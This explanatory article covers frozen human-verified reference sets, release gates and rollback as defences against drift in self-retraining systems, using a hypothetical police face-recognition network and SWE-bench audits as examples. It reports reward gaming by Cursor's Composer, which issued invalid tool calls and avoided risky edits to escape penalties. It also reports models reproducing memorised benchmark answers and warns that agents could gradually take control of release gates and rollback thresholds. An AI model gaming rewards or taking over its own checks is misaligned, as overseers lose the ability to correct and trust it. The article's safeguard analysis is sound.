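# Frozen human-verified reference sets and automatic rollback as safeguards against drift in self-maintaining systems

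## How self-maintaining systems drift and which safeguards are used

A frozen, human-verified reference set is a fixed collection of test cases whose correct answers people have checked. Engineers run every new version of a system on the same cases and compare the scores to detect when a version has got worse. Automatic rollback returns a system to an earlier stored version when its measured performance falls below a limit. Both guard against drift, in which a system's behaviour gradually departs from what its makers intended. Drift happens because the system changed, the world changed, or both.

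Drift is hardest to notice in self-maintaining systems, where software does the retraining, repair and release, and no engineer writes or approves each change. A programmer who breaks something by hand knows what they changed last, but in a self-maintaining system there may be nobody who knows this. The decline can also be too slow to look alarming in any single week. A system that loses half a percent of its correct answers every week has lost about 23 percent of them after a year.

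### A face-matching network and its weekly cycle

A hypothetical police force runs a large number of street cameras. Its software finds faces in the video, uses a neural network to turn each face into numbers that describe its features, and compares them with the numbers for photographs of wanted people. When a face and a photograph are close enough, the software logs a match and alerts an officer. Once a week, it retrains the neural network on the matches it has logged.

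In each cycle, the cameras log matches for seven days. The software then retrains the network on the log to produce a candidate, a new version proposed to replace the incumbent, which is the version now in service. Next, the software tests the candidate and applies a release gate, the rule for whether a candidate may replace the incumbent based on its test results. If the candidate passes, it goes onto the cameras, and the matches it logs over the next week become the training data for its successor.

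Companies already run loops like this, some of them much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor updates Composer, its model for writing code. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from customers' sessions, converts the customers' reactions into rewards and penalties, and adjusts the model accordingly. It then runs tests to check whether performance has dropped, and deploys the new version if the scores are good. Each round takes about five hours. LinkedIn's customer-support system, described in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), has a schedule closer to that of the cameras. Its improvement loop typically runs weekly, and it rewrites the model's instructions and search settings but not the model itself.

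### Three kinds of drift

Sometimes the update itself is bad. For example, a labelling script might swap two identity numbers, so that the camera network learns one man's face under another man's name. Large faults of this sort are usually easy to notice because the system fails outright. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017), which describes Google's platform for training and releasing models, warns that small bugs in the data can degrade a model over time in ways that are hard to detect and diagnose. In its example from the Google Play app store, several pieces of information were always present in the data that trained the store's recommendation model but always missing from the logs of the live service. Engineers found the mismatch only when they compared statistics from the two sources, and removing it raised app installs from the store's main page by 2 percent.

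A system can also drift when nobody changes it, because the world changes. Wanted people age and grow beards, and the city replaces its street lamps. Orrù, Marcialis and Roli (2019), in *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition*, list ageing, expression, lighting and pose among the variations that a single photograph cannot capture. Operators retrain systems to keep up with these changes. If a police force froze its face recognition network to avoid bad updates, the network would match current conditions a little less each year.

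Retraining a system on its own output poses a different danger, because errors feed into the next round of training. Suppose the network mistakes a passer-by for a wanted man, and the officer who gets the alert never corrects it. The system logs the passer-by's face under the wanted man's name. After retraining on that log, it places the two faces closer together. The following week it mistakes the passer-by for the wanted man again, this time from poorer angles, and makes the same mistake with the passer-by's brother.

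A test made from the same log would miss all of this. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, defines a model feedback loop as one in which training or validation data may depend on decisions based on the model's earlier predictions. The camera network's candidate model learned from the log, including its mistakes, so it agrees closely with the log. Its score on such a test can therefore rise while it gets worse at recognising people.

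The closest published experiments concern face recognisers that add new pictures to their own galleries. Such a recogniser starts with a few supervised photographs of each person and adds any later image that is close enough to them. To keep strangers out, it uses a stricter threshold for adding images than for ordinary recognition. Orrù and colleagues explain that strangers still get in because the first additions resemble the starting photographs, the next ones resemble those additions, and the gallery gradually drifts towards other people's faces as expressions and lighting become more extreme. In 2019 they knew of no face-verification product that used the technique, which they attributed to impostors and to the storage that growing galleries require.

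Their own experiments are more encouraging. They capped each gallery at between four and seven pictures and kept only those nearest the centre of a person's cluster. Over five rounds of updating on three sets of photographs, the galleries contained almost no impostors, and the recogniser made fewer errors than one that never updated. When they instead kept the pictures that differed most from one another, many impostors entered the galleries. The feedback is therefore not inevitable, and depends largely on which of its own outputs a system keeps. These tests still differ considerably from a street network. The three sets held 59, 187 and 16 people, five rounds is little more than a month of weekly retraining, and most of the faces that pass a police camera belong to nobody on the list.

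There is also a theoretical reason not to assume the worst. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, treats the quantity that a model learns to predict as a sum of two parts. One is a stable signal f*, which does not depend on the model, with strength α. The other is the influence of the version now in service, f(t), with strength β. If engineers retrain by least squares and add a penalty δ on large predictions, the next version is

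f(t+1) = (α·f* + β·f(t)) / (1 + δ).

Each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by β/(1 + δ). With β = 1.5 and no penalty, the distance grows by half every round and the model diverges. Raising the penalty to δ = 1 makes the distance shrink by a quarter every round, so the model settles on a multiple of the stable signal. Hardt proves that a suitable penalty makes the model settle however strong its own influence is, as long as α > 0.

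For the camera network, the stable signal is the true identity of the person in the picture. The network meets that proviso only if a source outside it adds this identity to the training data, such as an officer who corrects a false alert or a fingerprint check after an arrest. If the only label on a face is the network's own match, α is zero, f* drops out of the formula, and each version learns only from the previous one.

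Cursor's engineers encountered a milder form of the problem. They had been discarding every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because these commands carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. At another point, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it never wrote, and its rate of editing fell. People spotted both faults and corrected the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is easier to catch in live use than in simulation, since real customers notice when they don't get what they want. That is plausible for paying programmers, but a passer-by whom a camera has matched to the wrong name may never hear of the error and has no built-in way to report it.

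### Four safeguards and their places in the cycle

After retraining and before release, engineers test the candidate on the reference set, also called a gold or golden set, to check whether it still gets known cases right. For the cameras, this set might hold several thousand pairs of photographs for which people have determined the correct answer, or ground truth, as far as anyone can, from evidence other than the network's own log.

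Engineers freeze the reference set so that scores stay comparable. If the test cases changed every week, a fall from 97 to 95 percent could mean a worse network or a harder batch of faces. With the cases and answers fixed, the score can change only if the system changes or the grader that compares its outputs with the answers does. Engineers who also keep the grader fixed, or re-score the incumbent system whenever they change the grader, can attribute the difference to the system. For this reason, Orrù and colleagues tested every round of updating on the same independent batch of faces. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a vision model that learns from reviewed examples of its own mistakes. Its developers also reserve a fixed monitoring set to detect losses between versions, and they don't use it for training or for setting thresholds.

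Wang and colleagues write that LinkedIn "cannot rely on fixed gold sets" because its support system covers more than 36 languages and its help articles change constantly. LinkedIn instead uses automated evaluators and calibrates them from time to time against fresh human labels, so it still depends on people to decide what a right answer is. On 100 randomly sampled support chats, the evaluators agreed with people 87 percent of the time.

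Passing on the reference set shows only that a candidate can handle old cases. In shadow testing, engineers run the candidate on live inputs while software records its outputs and nobody acts on them. The candidate processes the same street video as the incumbent, but officers receive only the incumbent's matches. This lets engineers see how the candidate performs under current conditions without putting the people in the video at risk.

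Canary deployment goes a step further by giving the candidate real control over a small share of cases, perhaps one camera in fifty, while engineers compare its results with the incumbent's before a wider release. This lets them see what happens when officers act on the new version's alerts, since some mistakes come to light only after an officer has stopped someone and asked for a name.

In automatic rollback, software monitors a new version after release and, if performance drops past a set limit, restores the last known good version, a stored one that engineers assume worked. Its practical value depends on how quickly the force can undo a bad release. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of robots whose skills are updated by software, shows that a gate inspects a candidate before release, whereas rollback can only react to a version already in service. In that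 study's experiments, rollback fired when performance fell more than 15 percent below the median of the previous three rounds, so the robot had to perform badly first. The camera network would likewise have to send alerts about the wrong people before rollback began.

### From regression tests to agents that change agents

The practice grew out of software testing. A regression test is a stored input with its expected output, which programmers rerun after every change to check that they haven't broken something that used to work. For a calculator or a payroll program, the expected output is exact, and one failure is enough to stop a release. Every version of a learned model gets some cases wrong, and a better version may fail on a case that its predecessor got right, so engineers compare scores across many cases instead.

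By 2017 Google had built such comparisons into its release process. Baylor and colleagues describe models that train continuously, for instance on logs from the most recent days. Before a new model goes live, the platform runs a simple canary process to check that the model is safe to serve, including that it loads without crashing. The platform also compares the model's predictions with a fixed threshold and with the model in production. If the new model fails any check, the platform does not release it and alerts the team responsible. Google Play used this process with new models trained daily.

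The same account also describes problems with validation. If the training data accidentally contain the answer, the model passes validation with a good score but does poorly in service, where the answer is missing. No product team asked for validation when Google first built it, and few turned it on after hearing what it did, because it used computing time and could leave them serving an older model. Teams became eager to use it once a fault that validation would have prevented had reached their users.

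The Google platform released models automatically, but engineers still designed them. As of 2026, some of that work has passed to agents, which are AI programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) finds that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes one such platform, where software revises working agents' instructions and releases the revisions with no human author.

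AI companies have already automated a good part of their own development. Anthropic's model Claude writes 90 percent of the company's code, according to an early November news report, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026). This does not mean that Claude runs the development process. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were then doing research and engineering work at the company.

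Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, examined research prototypes and publicly documented industrial systems for testing and releasing software. Agents in these systems write patches and rerun tests, but none could change the approval gates, deployment policies or rollback thresholds without a human's approval. Barnes and colleagues do not expect this to last by itself. They describe how an organisation might let agents write patches, later let them edit the release procedure, and later still let them change a threshold. Each step might be sensible on its own, but the agents would eventually have effective control over what goes into service.

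### The small trusted group

If software takes over the rest of the work, the most important people are the curators, who choose, label and guard the reference set. A few specialists could check several thousand pairs of faces, and a camera network of any size could be tested on them each week. This arrangement appeals to anyone who wants to run automated force, meaning policing or military action in which machines select, track or act against people with little or no human involvement in each case. It raises the question of whether a small trusted group could keep such a system reliable for years by looking after the reference data, without the large staff that used to operate it.

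"Reliable" here means that the system does what its controllers specified. A reliable system can still be unlawful or unjust. If the controllers put the organisers of a peaceful protest on the wanted list, a network that finds every one of them and never stops anyone else is perfectly reliable. It would also score perfectly on a reference set of correctly labelled faces, because the labels record only who each person is, not whether the police have any right to look for them.

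## Building a reference set that people have verified

### Choosing the question and the cases

Curators begin by writing down the decision that the set will test. It should be a question with a right answer, such as "Do these two photographs show the same person?", rather than a general one like "Does the network recognise faces well?" The camera network makes the first judgement each time it sends or withholds an alert. The definition should also specify in advance how labellers handle awkward cases, such as a picture too blurred for anyone to tell.

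Next they collect the cases. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on the wanted list, a random sample of 5,000 faces from street video will more often than not contain no wanted person. Curators therefore over-sample, deliberately collecting more of the cases that are rare or harmful to get wrong. These include faces under a failing street lamp, wanted photographs that are ten years old, and brothers who resemble each other, because confusing them can put an innocent man in jail.

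An over-sampled set has a different mix of cases from real traffic, so its raw error rate needs to be reweighted. Suppose night pairs make up 40 percent of the set but only 10 percent of real traffic, and the network gets 1 percent of day pairs and 6 percent of night pairs wrong. Its error rate on the set is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 percent. Weighted by real traffic, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 percent. Engineers need the weighted figure for the network as a whole, but they also need a separate figure for each group, because a network can get worse at night while its average improves. Each group needs enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance.

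### Labelling the cases and settling disagreements

Several people then label each case separately, without seeing the network's answer. People who have seen it tend to agree with it, which lets the network's mistakes into the labels. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar precaution in a 2026 audit of a test for coding models, in which reviewers judged each task from the original materials before they used the automated analysis.

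To measure how well two labellers agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportions of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two labellers look at 1,000 pairs of photographs, each calls 100 of them matches, and they agree on 910. Chance alone would give 0.1² + 0.9² = 82 percent agreement, so kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Of the 100 pairs that one labeller calls matches, the other accepts only 55.

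The simplest way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote. If three labellers are each wrong 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same pair:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 percent.

With five such labellers the figure falls to about 0.1 percent.

But labellers' errors are often not independent. People find it harder to tell apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, so labellers who share a background also share this weakness. Suppose all three labellers misjudge the same 4 percent of pairs and make unrelated slips on about 1 percent of the rest. Each labeller is still wrong 5 percent of the time, but the majority is now wrong on just over 4 percent of the pairs, more than five times as often as before. Adding two more labellers from the same background would hardly reduce that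 error rate.

A curator who chose between the two sets by kappa would pick the worse one, where the labellers share a blind spot. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, kappa is about 0.81 when two labellers make independent errors and about 0.96 when they share the blind spot, because they then agree on most of their mistakes as well.

Disputed cases usually go to an adjudicator, a more experienced person who decides them. Unanimous mistakes never reach the adjudicator, so curators should also check a random sample of unanimous cases against evidence that doesn't depend on visual judgment. Experience alone is poor protection against mistakes. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that working passport officers accepted 14 percent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. For face images, fingerprints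 from an arrest establish identity much more reliably than a panel comparing photographs, and so does filming volunteers who have given their names.

Curators could instead discard every disputed case. The remaining labels would be cleaner, but the set would consist of pictures that people find easy, so engineers would learn least from it about the conditions in which the network is most likely to fail.

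### What wrong labels do to a score

Some wrong labels will survive all this. If 3 percent of the labels are wrong, a network that judged every pair correctly would score 97 percent, while one that made exactly the labellers' mistakes would score 100 percent. A release gate that compared these scores would put the worse network on the cameras. This can easily happen if the same people labelled the training data, because the network may have learned their mistakes.

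Errors on this scale are normal. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used software to flag labels that conflicted with trained models' confident predictions, then paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6 percent in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers had used for years to rank image recognisers. When they corrected the wrong image labels and scored models on those images alone, smaller models often beat larger ones that had done better on the original labels. The larger models had apparently learned more of the labellers' systematic mistakes.

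Finding errors by checking the labels that differ from good models' predictions takes little work, and curators of a face set could do the same. They would still need the random checks, because this method misses cases where the models' predictions match an incorrect label.

### Recording, locking and isolating the set

For every case, curators record which camera took the picture and when, what evidence established the person's identity, how each labeller voted, and who settled any dispute. Without this record, nobody can later tell a wrong label from a correct but surprising one. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every test score should come with an audit trail. The trail would cover what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, and what the makers did to limit leaks. If part of a test is cleaner than the rest,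 the trail would also give a separate score for that part.

The curators then lock the files and compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program derives from the files' contents. If anyone changes even one label, running the program again produces a different string. If the curators give the original string to someone outside the team, that person can confirm years later that the set hasn't changed. The hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, not labels that were already wrong. When the curators find such an error, they can issue a numbered new version with its own hash and score the incumbent on both versions, so that nobody mistakes a corrected label for a change in the network.

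The reference set also has to stay out of the training data. For the camera network, this means keeping the people in the set out of the weekly log, as well as their test photographs. If a wanted man in the set walks past a camera on Tuesday, the network will have trained on his face by the weekend, and its score on his test pictures can then rise without any improvement on other people. The safest way for curators to prevent this is to build part of the set from volunteers in another city, whom the cameras will never log.

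### The life of SWE-bench Verified

One of the best-documented human-verified sets tests AI models that write code. It derives from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. In SWE-bench, a model receives real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code accordingly. A grader then runs tests the model has not seen, including those the projects' programmers wrote for the original fix. The model's fix counts only if every test passes.

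OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tasks were hard or impossible to solve, and in August 2024 it and the benchmark's creators released a cleaned version. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the checking. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entrance test for labellers. Then 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people on each. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed any task that got a 2 or 3 from even one reviewer.

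That rule is much stricter than a majority vote, which suited the purpose because losing good tasks would do less harm than keeping bad ones. OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 33.2 percent of the cleaned set, compared with 16 percent of the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks rather than simply making the test easier. Even then, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

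The first outside estimate of the set's error rate was favourable, at between 5 and 10 percent. It came from Brand and Denain (2025), *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 by hand, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated to the whole set. They also noted that the sample was narrow, with nearly half of the tasks from a single project, the web framework Django.

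Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks made up 16 percent of the whole set, and the other 362 had not been audited. If none of the 82 could be solved, a perfect programmer would have scored less than 84 percent.

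Most of the faults were in how the tests defined a right answer. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular detail of the original fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Three labellers had reviewed each task and missed these faults, even though any one of them could reject a task. One likely reason is that they had to imagine how a correct fix might fail, whereas the auditors knew which tasks a strong model had failed.

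The audit also found that models had been exposed to some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details of the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for certain tasks, and Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. Like the face network that copies its labellers' mistakes, these models could score points by matching a faulty answer key, where a programmer who had only the description would have lost them.

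OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. A filter had flagged 286 of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty, and five engineers reviewed each of them. The engineers judged 249 broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of all 731 were broken. Some tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the parallel review. An audit that starts from a model's failures, as the one in February did, is unlikely to find such tasks, because models tend to pass them.

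Even while the 500 tasks were frozen, not everyone ran the same test. Epoch AI uses 484 of them because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the tools, computing environment and token limits it gives to models, and scores improved significantly although the tasks had hardly changed. The setup used to run a reference set therefore needs the same care as the grader.

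Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" as part of a programme of benchmark reviews that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its 2026 findings but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't recompute old scores using only the sound tasks.

The set had lasted 18 months as OpenAI's standard, after more careful checking than most police forces could arrange. Camera curators have one advantage, because a police force can keep its photographs private, while OpenAI drew its tasks from public code. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private. Keeping the tasks private would have prevented much of the contamination, but it would not have fixed the faulty tests.

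### Which decisions about force have a checkable answer

Whether a code change is good enough to accept is partly a matter of judgement, even when it passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed fixes for three of the benchmark's 12 projects and would have accepted only 68 percent of the original human fixes. The projects had accepted all of these fixes at the time, and the benchmark uses them as its gold answers. Standards may have tightened since then, and the three projects account for only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

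Decisions about force differ in the same way. Some involve questions of fact, such as whether two photographs show the same man, whether a number plate belongs to a stolen car, or whether the object in somebody's hands was a rifle or a camera tripod. The first may take a fingerprint to settle, and the last can be settled if someone recovered the object afterwards. Curators can build a sound reference set for such questions if they are willing to gather the evidence.

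"Hostile intent" is much harder to verify, because it concerns what a person is about to do. If a soldier shoots a man running towards a checkpoint, nobody learns whether the man meant to attack it, because the shooting stopped him before the prediction could be tested. Curators can collect cases in which nobody intervened, but in most of those somebody had already judged the person harmless, so curators can learn little from them about the people the system would pick out.

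The label "combatant" poses a further difficulty because it depends on law as well as facts. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross interpreted this rule in its 2009 *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. By its reading, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not. Many journeys fall between these two cases. Some of the experts the committee consulted objected to parts of the guidance and asked for their names to be left out. Two labellers can therefore agree on every visible fact about a truck and still label its driver differently.

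Labels of this sort also depend on how curators ask the question. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), some people described photographs of dogs, for example by saying whether a dog looked aggressive. Others saw a rule against aggressive dogs and judged whether each dog broke it. The descriptions implied more violations than people found when they applied the rule, and the two sets of labels differed by about 20 percentage points on average. Judging dogs in photographs is very different from judging people at a checkpoint, but a curator who used "looks threatening" labels to test a system that decides whom to detain would also be substituting descriptions for judgments about whether a rule applies.

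Curators can raise agreement among labellers by giving them a rulebook. If it defines a threat as anyone who runs towards a checkpoint with a long object, trained labellers will soon agree almost perfectly, but the high kappa will then measure how well they have learned the rule. The reference set records the curators' policy as much as any fact about the people in the pictures, especially if the curators picked labellers who already shared their views. A system that scores 98 percent on the set applies that policy consistently, which is useful to whoever wrote it. Someone who thinks the rule is wrong will find no mislabelled cases, because the labels follow the rule.

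The camera network avoids most of this as long as it is used only to identify people. If the force added an alert for "suspicious behaviour" and tested it in the same way, the new score would look just like the old one on a report, although fingerprints could not confirm any of the labels behind it. Curators of such a set should at least keep every labeller's vote, so that engineers can tell a case on which nine people agreed from one on which they split five to four. Engineers should be suspicious of a system's confident verdict on an evenly split case, whichever way it goes.

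## Deciding whether a new version passes, and how many examples that takes

A release gate uses test results to accept or reject a new version. It can accept a version that is worse than the current one, or reject one that is better. Both errors can happen even if every label is correct, because a reference set is only a sample of the faces the cameras will record. A network that would judge 96 percent of all pairs correctly might score 96.5 percent on one set of 2,000 pairs and 95.5 percent on another. Engineers should decide how large an error they can accept, and how often, before they collect the cases.

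### How many cases one score needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963, gives a worst-case answer. If the n test cases are independent draws from the traffic that matters, the chance that a system's measured score exceeds its true score by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose the force accepts one chance in 10,000 (δ = 0.0001) that the network's score is too high by five points or more. Since ln(10,000) is about 9.21, it needs 9.21 / 0.005, or about 1,840 cases. For a tolerance of one point, it needs 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000. Cutting the tolerance (ε) to a fifth multiplies the number of cases by 25, while cutting the risk (δ) from 5 percent to 0.01 percent only triples it.

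Hoeffding's formula works for any true score, so it requires more cases than necessary for accurate networks, whose scores vary less from sample to sample. If the true score is 97 percent, the tighter Chernoff bound gives about 4,700 cases for the one-point tolerance instead of 46,000. Scores for separate groups are much less certain. With only 200 night pairs and the same δ, the night score could be as much as 15 points too high under Hoeffding's formula. These figures all assume a single test of one network that wasn't chosen by its score on the same set. Reusing the set increases both the number of cases needed and the possible error.

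### Running both versions on the same cases

A gate usually compares two scores, each with its own error. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulates a gate that treats the two versions' results as independent and estimates the probability that the candidate is at least three points worse. With 200 cases, this probability averaged 0.249 when nothing had changed and 0.638 when the candidate really was five points worse, still below the 0.80 at which the gate blocks a release.

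Much of the noise in comparing two versions comes from which cases are sampled. If each version gets its own sample, one sample may happen to contain more blurred faces. Engineers remove this source of error by running both versions on the same cases. They then need a statistical test that accounts for the pairing, such as the one the statistician Quinn McNemar described in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies McNemar's test to language models that may have lost accuracy through optimisation, and explains that only the cases on which the two versions disagree matter.

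Suppose the incumbent judges 1,940 of 2,000 pairs correctly and the candidate judges 1,920 correctly. If the scores came from two separate samples, equally good networks would produce a gap at least this large in the incumbent's favour about 4 percent of the time. Now suppose both networks judged the same 2,000 pairs and disagreed on 40 of them, with the incumbent right on 30 and the candidate on 10. Equally good networks would produce a split at least this lopsided in the incumbent's favour only about 0.1 percent of the time. The second result is therefore much stronger evidence of a decline, even though the scores are the same.

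Comparing the two versions on each example also shows damage that the average hides. If a candidate fixes 31 daytime pairs but breaks 30 pairs of brothers, its average is higher than the incumbent's by one pair in 2,000. A gate based only on the average would release this candidate, even though it would make the cameras start confusing men with their brothers.

### SAGE, a gate that counts wins and losses

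*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents such a paired gate for agents that edit their own instructions. Each agent has a skill document that sets out its workflow, rules for using tools and guidance on making decisions. The underlying model stays fixed. A program called SkillOpt proposes edits to the document, and its standard gate keeps any edit that raises the average score on a validation set.

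SAGE runs the incumbent and the candidate on identical cases and counts two things. A win is a case that the candidate solves and the incumbent does not, and a regression is the reverse. With w wins and l regressions, the weighted gain is

w − λl,

where λ is at least 1. At λ = 2, every broken case cancels two repaired ones. A police force might choose such a value if it considered a new wrongful match worse than a missed one that the network already misses.

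Next comes an exact binomial test on the w + l discordant cases, those on which the versions disagree. To break even, a candidate has to win a share q = λ/(1 + λ) of them, which is half at λ = 1 and two thirds at λ = 2. The test gives the probability that a candidate which only breaks even would win at least w:

p = P[Bin(w + l, q) ≥ w].

Bin(m, q) is the number of successes in m independent tries, each with success probability q. At λ = 1 this is the exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test. Five wins to three losses gives p = 93/256, or about 0.36, so a candidate only as good as the incumbent would do at least this well more than a third of the time. Eight wins to none gives 1/256, or about 0.004. The net gain alone does not determine p, because 28 wins to 20 losses is also a net gain of eight but gives about 0.16. At λ = 2, eight to none gives about 0.04, and five to three fails before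 the test is run because 5 − 2 × 3 is negative.

SAGE also caps regressions as a share of the cases the incumbent solves. Suppose a new face network fixes 50 pairs and breaks 25 of the 1,940 that the incumbent judges correctly. At λ = 1 it passes the binomial test (p is about 0.003). But it has broken 1.3 percent of the pairs the incumbent solved, so a cap of 1 percent would reject it.

The gate accepts an edit only if the weighted gain is positive, p is below a chosen level α, and regressions stay within the cap τ. Otherwise it abstains and keeps the incumbent, even without evidence that the candidate is worse. If engineers set λ, α and τ all to 1, the gate accepts any rise in the average, as the standard gate does. With stricter settings, it accepts a subset of the edits that the standard gate would accept.

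Wang, Xia and colleagues compared the two gates using four models (DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6) on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, spreadsheets, search questions, office documents and simulated household tasks. SkillOpt proposed the edits in every run, and both gates had the same number of proposals and the same token budget. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, accepted edits broke 36.5 percent of solved cases on LiveMath, the mathematics benchmark, under the other gate and 0 percent under SAGE. On OfficeQA, the office document benchmark, the rates were 42.8 percent and 0 percent.

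The final scores are better evidence, because a gate that rejected everything would also break nothing. SAGE's scores were higher than the standard gate's in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. With DeepSeek-V4, the LiveMath score was 48.78 under SAGE and 34.15 under the standard gate. Most of the benefit came from pairing, since SAGE gained 6.20 points even without the binomial test.

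The paper also argues that SAGE helps most where the standard gate does the most damage, but its results support this only weakly. With DeepSeek-V4, the standard gate's regression rate was 16.6 percent on spreadsheets and 2.5 percent on household tasks, yet SAGE gained 3.7 points on spreadsheets and 6.3 on household tasks.

SAGE handles only outcomes that are right or wrong, and its test controls the error for a single comparison. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same kind of paired test but spreads one error budget across every candidate a search may produce, because engineers reuse the test cases.

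### What a strict gate costs

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found no such advantage for strict gates. In a study with hypotheses fixed in advance, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four proposals in each, and Hu and Tang measured the results on 600 separate cases. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, loops that required a new version to pass a McNemar test at the 5 percent level finished 7.4 points below loops that kept any version with a better score. The gap was 12.3 points with a larger model. Two other cautious rules also failed to beat the simple one over whole runs.

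Part of the reason is that the smallest test sets held 16 cases, and a candidate needs at least five wins and no losses to bring p below 0.05. Many real improvements fall short of that on 16 cases. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured the same problem with 40 tasks. Its paired test passed a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8 percent of decisions, while a gate that accepted any higher score passed it in 96 percent. Relaxing the significance level from 0.05 to 0.20 raised the paired test's pass rate to 54 percent.

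The starting point probably explains some of the disagreement with SAGE. Hu and Tang's models began with a one-sentence instruction. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites improved it, so a gate that rejected them gave up a lot of improvement. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites helped. A camera network that has run for a year is closer to the later rounds, where most changes do harm and a cautious gate gives up less improvement.

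The simple rule also overstates progress. Suppose four candidates are all as good as the incumbent, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the four will look about one point better than the incumbent on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang saw a strong form of it when they gave a newer model an instruction that already worked well. In loops that kept any better score on the same 16 cases, the measured gain on TREC was 12.5 points, while accuracy on separate cases fell by 2.2. With 256 cases, the measured gain was 5.4 points and the gain on separate cases was 4.3. Engineers can avoid much of this error by scoring the winner again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

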